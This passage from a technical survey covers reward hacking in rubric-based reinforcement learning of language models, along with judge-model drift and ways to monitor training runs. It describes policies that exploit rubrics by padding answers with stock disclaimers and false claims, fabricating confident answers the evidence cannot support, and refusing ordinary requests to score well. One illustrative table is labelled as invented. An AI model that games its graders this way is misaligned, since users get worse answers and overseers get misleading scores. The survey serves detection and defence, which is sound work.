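The judge makes no mistake here. No criterion covers drug interactions, so the false claim doesn't lower the long answer's score, which is 1.0, compared with 0.8 for the short answer. If a GRPO group contains two answers of each kind, the long ones get an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1.

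The medical policy changed in much the same way. The share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a stock sentence can often satisfy. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false didn't rise (−0.01). So the policy apparently made more claims at about the same error rate. The judges score factual correctness by the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more, so a longer answer at the same error rate gets a lower score. That seems reasonable in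 medicine, where each false claim can do harm.

Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they didn't change the rubrics to see whether the problem went away. Ryu and colleagues later changed the reward. Giving the existing fault criteria more weight raised the win rate only from 3.1% to 8.5%. Also rewarding the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct raised it to 68.0%. These results support the view that the original reward lacked a penalty for unneeded and false content. They also suggest that the 90-to-9 split isn't the whole cause, probably because the existing fault criteria name only a few of the faults an answer can have.

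### Whether judges without a rubric are the better standard

The prompt for the rubric-free judges included instructions to rate conciseness, count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions are sensible, but they describe almost exactly the faults the policy had developed, so the judges weren't neutral and some of the 78.4% may come from the prompt. Lukassen and colleagues found that newer judges also tend to mark down padding.

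The result was much weaker on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight falls on faults. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points, and the judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 57% of prompts, excluding ties.

Evidence from human experts is mixed too. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares judges' overall preferences with the majority view of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but Claude 4 Sonnet agreed only 50.0% of the time. In *ResearchQA* (2025), rubrics made judges better at predicting which of two answers experts would prefer. They narrowed the gap between GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other from 12.7% to 9.6%. But those answers didn't come from a policy trained on the rubrics, and a rubric could well improve judgments of ordinary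 answers while still misleading the judge on answers optimised to satisfy it.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on a weighted sum of detailed criteria also roughly halved the score on separate criteria written by physicians. This result doesn't depend on rubric-free preferences, so the decline is probably real, though the 78.4% is a poor guide to how often patients or doctors would prefer the original answers.

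### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

A rubric can also contain a wrong criterion, which an accurate judge will then enforce. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens when language models write the rubrics. It used 169 tasks in which the supplied evidence can't support the answer the question demands, so an honest answer has to say that the evidence is insufficient.

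One task is to give, as a single percentage, how likely ivermectin is to prevent certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence contains no prevention trials and no such figure. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant no chance of benefit. An answer that asserted 0.0% then scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

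Each test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes the answer it expects to score highest, honest or not.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest one against the rubric.
4. Opus 5 checks the high-scoring attempt against a certificate, a list of what an honest answer may and may not claim.

The rubric counts as exploited if the attempt scores at least as high as the honest answer and violates the certificate. Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks. Qin and colleagues also report results on 45 hard tasks, chosen because the rubrics of at least two of three reference models had failed on them. The table gives six of the eleven:

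| Rubric writer | Exploited, 150 tasks | Exploited, 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |

Rubrics written directly from the certificates were never exploited on the hard tasks, partly because the final check uses the same certificates. A crude generic rubric that asked for decisive answers and penalised hedging was exploited 64% of the time. Seven of the eleven models had higher exploitation rates, perhaps because specific criteria give the attacker a list of claims to make. Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly, with the rate for Sonnet 5 falling from 67% to 49%.

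The exact rates are uncertain, because changing only the model that made the final check moved the exploitation rate from 33.3% to 75.6% on one set of 45 rubrics and attacks. The attacker also set out to cheat, which an ordinary policy doesn't. When Qin and colleagues had Claude Sonnet write five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric, 13 tasks had at least one honest answer, and the top-scoring answer was honest on all 13. But a long GRPO run searches much harder for high-scoring answers than picking the best of five does, and Qin and colleagues didn't train a policy on these rubrics.

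*RubricBench* (2026) describes a similar case. A user asked for code that converts SQL to another database's format "for all cases", which is impossible. The machine-written rubric penalised a correct refusal for containing no code and rewarded an invented solution.

### Telling good answers from the best ones

Other rubrics have no bad criteria but stop being useful once answers are good. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the best answers matter most. If training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ reaches its optimum, the probability of an answer $y$ is

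$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy and $r$ the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, training raises the probability of an answer with a reward of 1.0 about 150 times as much as that of an answer with a reward of 0.5. Mistakes in ranking poor answers therefore hardly matter, because the trained policy rarely produces them. In their calculations, a reward that ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly came close to the best possible win rate after a moderate amount of training. A reward that reversed the order of the top answers looked fine early on, and then the win rate collapsed.

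Their method starts with a rubric written by GPT-4.1. It takes the two highest-scoring answers from a pool written by stronger models, has GPT-4.1 identify what distinguishes them, and adds that to the rubric. In one medical case, two excellent answers tied until the rubric asked for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The table shows how well each rubric ranked pairs of strong answers, and how policies trained from Qwen3-8B-Base did in medicine:

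| Rubric | Strong pairs ranked correctly | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Refined on one good pair | 42.2% | 22.4% | 29.1 |
| Refined on one excellent pair | 45.8% | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Refined on four excellent pairs | 49.2% | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Four excellent pairs from varied models | 47.9% | 34.4% | 35.1 |

The first column is below 50% because Zhang and colleagues count ties as errors, so it doesn't mean the rubrics were worse than guessing. The gain of about 5 points on HealthBench is better evidence than the win rate, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided the win rate. In longer runs, results also began to fall later with the refined rubrics.

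This method may not fix the imbalance between criteria that reward the presence of content and criteria that penalize faults. GPT-4.1 was instructed to write the initial rubric by thinking of everything a perfect answer would include and adding a criterion for each element. Of the refinements, 16.7% required explicit statements or justifications, and only 6.6% added penalties or prohibitions.

### How to audit a rubric

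The first step in checking a rubric is to sort its criteria into those that reward content and those that penalise faults, then calculate the fault criteria's share of the total weight. There is no established minimum for this share, but 8.6% coincided with a large loss of quality and 22.5% with a small one. It also helps to read the fault criteria, because ten criteria against rudeness won't catch a false claim about drug interactions.

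The next check is how much an answer can get wrong and still score well. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest score an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. If the suitability and dose criteria are the essential ones in the ibuprofen rubric, an answer that leaves out the dose keeps 80%. Across 60 expert-written rubrics, the average score kept was 95%. The paper also reports that 10 of 48 rubrics tended to give more weight to less essential criteria, though a language model playing five expert personas judged what was essential.

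One way to find criteria that boilerplate can satisfy is to write a generic answer with a disclaimer, tidy headings and advice to consult a professional, then grade it against every rubric in the training set. If the answer passes a criterion, the policy can meet that criterion without addressing the question. The ibuprofen example suggests a second test, which is to add a few irrelevant or false sentences to a good answer and grade it again. If the score doesn't fall, the rubric doesn't penalise this padding.

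The developer can also check how much of a score depends on length. HealthBench Professional, a later test based on clinicians' conversations, deducts about 2.9 points per 1,000 characters above 2,000, according to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). At that rate, the medical policy trained by Mahmoud and colleagues would keep less than 3 of the 13.5 points it gained on its rubrics. This is only a rough guide, because the deduction was designed for other prompts. Short answers can also leave out necessary content. In *MDIA* (2026), which tested a medical system on the same benchmark, answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average rubric score, 0.47 compared with 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters.

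Using a language model to find missing criteria is less reliable. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, used five models to check the physician-written rubrics of HealthBench Professional. The models' majority vote classified 89.1% of the rubrics as lacking a criterion that the prompt implied, but the share labelled "hackable" ranged from 1.6% to 41.9% across models. When Aich and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a mixture of sound and deliberately damaged rubrics, it correctly identified only 18% of the sound ones.

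The most informative check is to repeat the comparison that exposed the problem, with the same judge comparing pairs of answers with and without the rubric. The pairs contain answers from the original model and from a short trial run, since the original model's answers alone may not exploit the gaps. Experts who don't know which model wrote which answer then review the pairs on which the two verdicts differ. If they side with the rubric-free verdict, their reasons show which criteria are missing. More agreement among language models can't replace this expert review. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubric wording made judges agree more with each other but not with people.

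## Keeping scores comparable when the judge model changes

Even a well-audited rubric gives comparable scores only while the same judge applies it. A judge that a developer means to keep frozen can still change, because it often runs on the servers of another company, which controls the weights and the software around them. Some changes have no effect on training with GRPO, but others produce false training signals or mislead the developer about how the run is going.

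### How a judge meant to be frozen can change

The easiest cause to avoid is an alias, a model name that points to whichever version the provider currently recommends. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, traced one alias, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine providers they examined also offer versioned names, but only two publish a list of which version each alias points to. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classes using an alias instead of a dated version as a programming defect.

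A dated version is available only until the provider retires it, as happened when OpenAI shut down its judge models. Sunkavalli lost a judge partway through the essay-scoring study, when the provider restricted Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model after it had scored the Portuguese essays but not the English ones. Another host may keep a model for longer. For example, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September.

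The same model may grade differently on another host. Hosts may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory (quantization), which can alter the output. Only one of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined disclosed the precision. Microsoft's Azure also applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Such a filter could stop a judge from grading a medical answer about overdoses.

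Providers can also change a model without changing its name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, quantization and new system prompts among the possible changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 hosted models at 10 providers for more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to a single token. This test is sensitive, so some of the changes may have been too small to alter a judge's verdict.

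Developers can also shift scores, and editing the grading prompt can move them more than replacing the model does. In *Who Drifted*, telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade more strictly changed its average scores by −0.23 to +0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the criterion and the dataset. Replacing it with Gemini 3.5 Flash changed them by −0.01 to +0.07. Rubric edits can also change which answers a judge prefers. Temperature seems to matter less for the average score. When Sunkavalli lowered it from 0.7 to 0, no judge's average moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

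At temperature zero a model always picks the most probable next token, but repeated scores can still differ. How a graphics processor rounds numbers depends partly on how many requests it handles together, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Only one of Sunkavalli's 11 judges gave identical scores every time at temperature zero. For the least repeatable judge, the setting removed just 38% of the variation between runs. It also doesn't protect against a version change, because the provider can still replace the model.

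### A dated hosted version or local weights

A developer who wants a frozen judge can choose a dated version on a provider's service, or download open weights and run them locally:

| | Dated hosted version | Open weights run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed, if the provider keeps to its documentation | Fixed, and a file hash can confirm it |
| Serving software and precision | The provider can change them | The developer controls them |
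| Availability | Ends when the provider retires the version | Lasts as long as the developer keeps the files |
| Choice of models | Includes the strongest | Open-weight models only |

Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider verify which model is answering. The hosting company Replicate comes closest. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a developer can return to the exact version it used before.

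Local weights are the safer choice for a long run, or for results that others may want to reproduce a year later. The loss of quality can be small, since GPT-OSS-120B closely matched the frontier models. But the developer also has to keep the inference software and numerical precision the same, as well as the prompt and settings.

### What a changed score does under GRPO

Suppose a new judge gives every answer exactly 0.1 less than the old one. The effect on training depends on which judge scores which rollout:

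| Group of four answers | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good, old judge scores all | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Equally good, new judge scores all | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Equally good, new judge scores the last two | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Different quality, old judge scores all | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Different quality, new judge scores all | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
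| Different quality, new judge scores the first and third | 0.70, 0.75, 0.60, 0.65 | +0.45, +1.34, −1.34, −0.45 |

If one judge scores the whole group, the shift in scores between judges cancels out. If four equally good answers are split evenly between two judges, training reinforces two and suppresses the other two only because different judges scored them. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores, a gap of 0.01 between the judges would produce the same advantages as a larger gap.

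Scores from different judge models can get mixed when a provider redirects an alias in the middle of a training step, when requests go to two hosts, or when the developer's software sends failed calls to a backup model. A random split adds noise, which is less harmful than a split that depends on the answer. For example, if long answers tended to time out and go to a more lenient backup, the policy would learn to write long answers.

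A uniform shift is also unrealistic. A judge that returns pass/fail verdicts can't lower every answer's score by 0.1, because it becomes stricter by failing particular criteria it used to pass. If a new judge no longer accepts "do not exceed the recommended dose" as a dosage limit, answers that rely on this sentence lose 3/14 under the earlier medical rubric and the others lose nothing. That may well be an improvement, but it changes the target the policy trains towards.

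A change in the spread of the scores can matter too. If a new judge halves every score difference between answers, the advantages stay the same as long as the judge supplies the whole reward. If a program supplies part of the reward, as in OpenAI's security example, the program's part counts for more. In the extreme case, the judge gives every answer in the group the same score. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that when a reward combines such a score with a test of whether the solution works, the test alone determines how the answers rank.

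Decisions that depend on the level of the score go wrong even when scores from the two judges are not mixed. If a developer plans to stop training at an average of 0.80 and a stricter judge gives 0.72 where the old one would have given 0.82, the developer would keep training and might over-optimise the policy. Checkpoints scored by different judges also stop being comparable. If the old judge gave step 200 a score of 0.70 and the new one gives step 300 a score of 0.66, the developer might discard the later policy even though it is better. Rules that drop prompts once their average reward is high enough go wrong too.

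### How far scores move between versions

Three studies from 2026 measured how the scores of the same answers change when the judge is replaced. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ran the most controlled one in October, with 14,882 judge calls and an analysis plan they fixed in advance. The judges scored up to 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences. The main comparisons used three pairs of open-weight models, each with an older and a newer version from the same family, and recorded the exact weights. Two more pairs ran on providers' services.

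Zhang and Yang describe the score that judge version $v$ gives to an item $x$ as

$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v\big)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the judge's assessments of the item on several qualities, such as soundness and novelty. The weights $w_v$ combine them, $b_v$ is a constant, and $g_v$ is an increasing function that turns the result into a score. A change in $b_v$ shifts all the scores up or down. A change in the direction of $w_v$ can reverse the ranking of two items, and a flatter $g_v$ reduces resolution by giving different items the same score.

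Sunkavalli's August audit of essay scoring measured five changes of version on 977 Brazilian essays. In November, Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before it announced its decisions. The main comparison used randomly drawn papers, 183 for Claude and 60 for Gemini. The table lists how the average changed in all three studies (SD is the standard deviation of the scores):

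| Older and newer judge | Items | Change with the newer judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | Proposals | 0.33 SD more lenient |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | Proposals | 0.11 SD stricter, within the margin of error |
| Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 | Proposals | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| GPT-5.4 and 5.5 | Proposals | 0.73 SD stricter |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Essays | 45 points of 1,000 more lenient |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | Essays | 133 points stricter |
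| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Essays | 19 points stricter |
| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | Essays | 125 points more lenient |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | Essays | 71 points stricter |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 | Papers | Share rated acceptable fell from 62% to 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Papers | Share rated acceptable fell from 68% to 15% |

The newer judge was more lenient in four of these eleven changes, although newer judges are often said to be stricter. A developer therefore can't guess the correction from the release date or from what happened at the previous update.

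Changing the prompt doesn't reliably remove the gap either. Guo told both Claude versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted, but the older one still rated 92% of the papers acceptable and the newer one 12%. Part of the gap comes from the reviews the judges write before they score. Guo removed the scores from these reviews and had each version rate the other's text. Using the newer version's reviews alone lowered the share of papers rated acceptable by 35 percentage points for Claude and 51 for Gemini. When the reviews were rewritten in a neutral format, Opus 5.5's listed 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6's listed 12, and another model found support in the paper for most of the weaknesses from both. So the newer judge may be stricter largely because it finds more faults.

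#### Silent drift

Before collecting data, Sunkavalli registered the hypothesis that version changes cause "silent drift", in which a judge becomes stricter or more lenient while its agreement with human graders stays the same. A developer who monitored only agreement would miss this drift. The data refuted the hypothesis. All five version changes shifted the average score, but four clearly shifted agreement too, and the result for Llama was inconclusive.

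This tested known switches between versions, not whether a single version changes unannounced over time. To check for unannounced changes during the study, Sunkavalli had the judges score the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, at the day boundary and at the end. Sunkavalli reported no change in a judge from these checks, apart from the withdrawal of Claude Sonnet 4. But the checks seem to have covered only about two days, which is too short to say much about drift over weeks or months.

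#### Changed rankings

A changed ranking is more serious than a changed level under GRPO, because it alters which answers training reinforces. Zhang and Yang compared how each pair of judges ranked the proposals, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

| Older and newer judge | Kendall's tau | Share of the top 30% replaced | Part beyond the effect of rerunning one version |
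|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | 0.61 | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | 0.51 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.18 | 59% | 14 points |

Mistral has the most striking turnover, but the last column shows that much of it would have occurred without a new version because the older Mistral judge was so inconsistent. Gemma has the clearest change in ranking, and it shows that a new ranking can be better than the old one. The newer Gemma gave lower scores to proposals that human reviewers had rated poorly and higher scores to those they had rated well, and it was much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones.

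In Guo's study, the two Claude versions' rankings of 57 papers correlated at 0.73, while two runs of the same version on a smaller sample correlated at 0.87 and 0.94. The versions therefore agreed far more on how the papers ranked than on which were good enough. Neither study quite matches the training setting, because both compare different proposals or papers, whereas GRPO compares several answers to one prompt, which are usually harder to tell apart.

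A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a July audit by Yang and colleagues, tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four sets of human-labelled judgments. Only two of the 18 steps from one model to the next reliably improved accuracy, both from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B. The larger gain was from 46% to 62%. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy on pairwise comparisons by more than 2.2 points. A developer who upgrades the judge mid-project may therefore lose comparability without gaining accuracy.

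#### Lost resolution

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of Zhang and Yang's proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, and its lists of defects separated sound from flawed proposals better than its predecessor's did. It failed to turn these assessments into useful scores. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the same model didn't have this problem on a set of code reviews. A judge that passes a test on one task or with one prompt can therefore be useless with another.

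Such a judge would stall GRPO. If each of eight rollouts had an independent 93% chance of getting the most common score, all eight would get that score in 56% of groups. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses two measures that would reveal the problem: the share of answer pairs within a group that have equal rewards, and the share of groups whose rewards are all equal. Both are useful because a group can have many ties and still give a signal. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, more than half the pairs tie, but the model still learns to avoid the two weaker answers.

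### What training runs add

Most of this evidence comes from judges that evaluate fixed material. The exception is *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), which ran GRPO with two versions of Jev, the commercial classifier that returns probabilities. For harmful requests, the reward was 1 minus Jev's estimate of the probability that the answer was harmful.

When a new version of Jev came out, Lee and colleagues re-scored 4,324 labelled items for $0.14. The two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of the items in each dataset. On the main test set, the number of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed fell from 30 to 29. Their existing confidence threshold of 0.93 still met their accuracy requirement. Recomputing it would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two items, so they kept 0.93. That seems a sensible precedent, since adjusting the threshold for every small fluctuation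 would itself cause drift.

Training with either version led to the same broad pattern: fewer harmful answers got past the judge by the end. But no run switched versions partway through. The Llama policies were trained with one version and the Qwen policies with the other, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the change. It also covered only one update, which hardly altered the verdicts. How a policy responds when its judge changes substantially mid-run is still untested.

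Lee and colleagues provide indirect evidence that coarser scores can change what a policy learns, not only how fast it learns. In two runs, they rounded Jev's probability to a reward of 0 or 1, which made the score coarser without changing the judge. The share of harmful-prompt groups without any training signal rose from 70–75% to 92%. The share of answers that were harmful but confidently passed, as measured by their main reference judge, rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, whereas it fell in all 11 runs that used the full probability.

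### Telling a changed judge from a changed policy

When scores fall, either the answers have become worse or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* describes a way to find out which. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of answers, called the anchor set, which the current judge re-scores at regular intervals. Changes in the system under test can't alter these answers, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge.

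For each criterion, the method keeps a running number that starts at 1. After each re-scored anchor, it multiplies that number by

$$1 + \lambda\,(\tilde q_0 - \tilde g)$$

where $\tilde g$ is the gap between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\tilde q_0$ is the average gap at the start. The size of the bet, $\lambda$, depends only on earlier anchors. A second number with the sign reversed covers changes in the other direction. If the judge hasn't changed, each factor is 1 on average, and the probability that a given number ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Five criteria need ten numbers, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. The usual method, a significance test repeated after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

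A separate monitor tracks the scores of new answers. A stricter judge lowers these scores as well as the anchor scores, and can trigger the new-answer alarm first, so the method waits a set time before attributing the drop to the system. If the anchor alarm goes off within that time, the method attributes the drop to a change in the judge.

How well this works depends mainly on the number of anchors and how often the judge re-scores them. This table shows how often the method noticed the switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, in 60 simulated streams for each dataset:

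| Anchors | Frequency of re-scoring | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One per 20 new answers | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | One per 8 | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | One per 5 | 100% | 83% |

With the largest set of anchors and a waiting period of 300 answers, the method also correctly attributed the effect of the stricter prompt to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of assistant answers and in all 120 streams of summaries. With too few anchors, the method can attribute a change to the wrong source, which can be worse than missing it. In one test with 50 anchors and a large artificial shift, it attributed 48 of 60 changes to the system when they came only from the judge.

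A training run can use a simpler version. A policy's scores are supposed to change, so the monitor for new answers is less useful, but the anchors work in the same way. The developer can also re-score the whole set at once and compare each answer with its own earlier score. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of $\delta$ with a standard test, the number of anchors should be about

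$$n \approx 7.8\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual changes. If $s$ is 0.10, about 31 anchors can reveal a shift of 0.05, but a shift of 0.02 takes about 195. Sunkavalli's results fit this pattern. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect the four larger version changes, while the 19-point change needed about 100.

Anchors can't reveal that a fixed judge has become less accurate on the policy's new answers.

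### Replacing a judge

The following procedure combines advice from these studies with the requirements of GRPO:

1. Record the judge's exact version or file hash, the host, precision, settings, prompt and rubric. Yang and colleagues also recommend keeping the raw output and noting each verdict that the program couldn't read, because a rule for unreadable verdicts can change scores without any change in the judge.
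2. Before training, save an anchor set of about 200 answers. For GRPO, it should contain several answers to each of a few dozen prompts, including some from a short trial run. Have the judge score the set twice to measure its normal variation, and have experts label it.
3. Re-score the anchors on a schedule. Doing this every 20 steps in a 600-step run adds about 6,000 calls to the 1.23 million in the earlier cost example, or 0.5%.
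4. Store the judge's version with every score, and have the training program reject any group that contains more than one. If a call fails, retry the same judge or drop the rollout.
5. When a provider announces a retirement, finish the run with the old judge if there is time. Otherwise, have both judges score the anchors while the old one is still available, and compute the advantages that each would have produced.

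Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge first for lost resolution, then for changed rankings, and last for a changed score level. They recommend against using the new judge if it gives the same score in more than half of the results or barely separates good items from bad ones. They recommend keeping the old judge or re-scoring if the two judges' rankings agree less than repeated rankings from either judge alone. Calibration is only for cases where the level alone has changed. They chose these thresholds after seeing much of their data. The ranking rule is strict and would flag all three open-weight judge changes, including the one from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, which they describe as mainly a change of level.

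Adapted to a training run, the choices are:

| What the anchors show | Training | Past scores and thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Many more ties | Stop, then test another prompt or judge | Keep the old scores separate |
| Different order within groups, beyond normal variation | Stop, and have experts decide which order is right before starting a new run | Re-score saved answers with the new judge |
| Same order, different level | Continue from the next full step | Re-score saved answers, or calibrate |

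Re-scoring is usually better than calibrating because it doesn't depend on a fixed relation between the two judges. It is also cheap if the developer has kept the answers. At the prices used earlier, re-scoring 1,000 validation answers from each of 15 checkpoints would cost about $11 with GPT-4o-mini and $250 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Calibration means fitting a formula that converts one judge's scores to the other's scale, or both judges' scores to a human scale. In Sunkavalli's study, calibrating Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately on 100 human-scored essays reduced the false 133-point drop to about zero on average, though a single calibration could still be off by about 13 points. But for Gemma, every formula Zhang and Yang tried predicted the new scores less well than leaving the old ones unchanged. A developer who has to calibrate should therefore fit the formula on one part of the anchor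 set and test it on the rest.

A threshold based on rank is less sensitive to an overall rise or fall in scores. When Guo had each Claude version select its own top 30% of papers, the two versions agreed on 83% of papers, compared with 57% when they used their ordinary ratings. A stopping rule could similarly be based on how often the judge scores the current policy's answer above a saved answer from an earlier checkpoint. Whenever the judge changes, the new one has to score both answers.

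## Monitoring a training run and reducing exploitation

Careful testing before a run can't rule out exploitation, because the policy may learn to write kinds of answers the judge wasn't tested on. So the developer also has to monitor the run, stop it in time, and change the reward if the same problem keeps coming back.

### What to record

Training reward rises during both exploitation and real improvement, so it can't distinguish them on its own. The most useful additional measurement is a reference judge's score on a fixed sample of prompts outside the training set. Yang and colleagues collected this score every 20 steps, and Mahmoud and colleagues did so every 25 in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The training judge should grade the same answers against the same full rubric. A widening gap between the two judges' scores is a warning sign of exploitation, while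 a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter.

Average answer length is easy to record. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 2.8 times with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Because length grew with both judges, it can't be used to tell which run has a problem, but a sudden increase is a good reason to read some answers. The share of answers that reach the length limit is also worth plotting. It reached 100% late in the science run by Yang and colleagues.

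Diversity usually falls when a policy settles on a template. One measure is entropy, which falls as the policy concentrates its probability on fewer possible next tokens. Another is repetition within an answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that a repetition score for stories rose from 11.5 to 13.6 after training on rubric rewards, and fell to 7.5 with a different training method. The rubric-trained model also put stray symbols in the middle of sentences, which a repetition count can miss.

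The share of groups in which every answer gets full marks is worth plotting separately from other ties. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *OPD Before RL* that all eight answers got full marks in 41.2% of groups late in one run. Many of those answers only claimed to contain what the rubric required. If a reference judge also gives full marks to the answers in such groups, the prompts have become too easy; otherwise, the policy is fooling the training judge.

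Someone should also read about 20 randomly chosen answers at each check. If a trick appears in 10% of answers, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one example. Reading is the main protection when both judges share a weakness, as happened with the policy that earned high scores by refusing ordinary requests.

### A stopping rule

A simple rule is to stop when either of these happens:

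1. The reference score is at least 0.03 below its best value at two checks in a row.
2. Five checks pass without a new best value.

The developer then goes back to the checkpoint with the best reference score.

The margin of 0.03 depends on the sample size. Suppose the change in score between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts. With 300 prompts, the average change has a standard error of 0.25/√300, or about 0.014, so a drop of 0.03 is roughly two standard errors. The best of many noisy scores is also partly luck, so the rule waits for a second low score.

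The figures in this table are invented:

| Step | Training reward | Reference score | Average length in words | Groups with all full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 210 | 1% |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 260 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 310 | 6% |
| 150 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 350 | 10% |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 430 | 17% |
| 250 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 560 | 26% |
| 300 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 690 | 35% |

The reference score peaks at step 150. The drop at step 200 is too small to count, but the scores at steps 250 and 300 are 0.04 and 0.05 below the peak. The developer therefore stops at step 300 and keeps the policy from step 150. The developer might have found the problem 100 steps earlier by reading answers at step 200, when their length jumped and the reference score stalled.

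The limit of five checks matters when the decline is slow. In the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score peaked at step 250 and had fallen by only 1.9 points by step 450. A 3-point margin might never have stopped that run, but with checks every 25 steps, the five-check limit would have stopped it at step 375.

If the training reward and the reference score fall together, unstable training or a change in the judges is a more likely cause than exploitation. Re-scoring the anchor set helps distinguish these causes.

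### The self-internalization gap

Grading every check with frontier judges is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a signal that needs no judge. The self-internalization gap measures how differently the policy behaves when it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint, they:

1. put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled 10 answers to each of 300 test prompts;
2. computed how probable the policy found each of those answers with the rubric in view;
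3. removed the rubric and computed how probable the same policy found the same answers;
4. averaged the difference.

In symbols, for $N$ prompts and $K$ answers per prompt,

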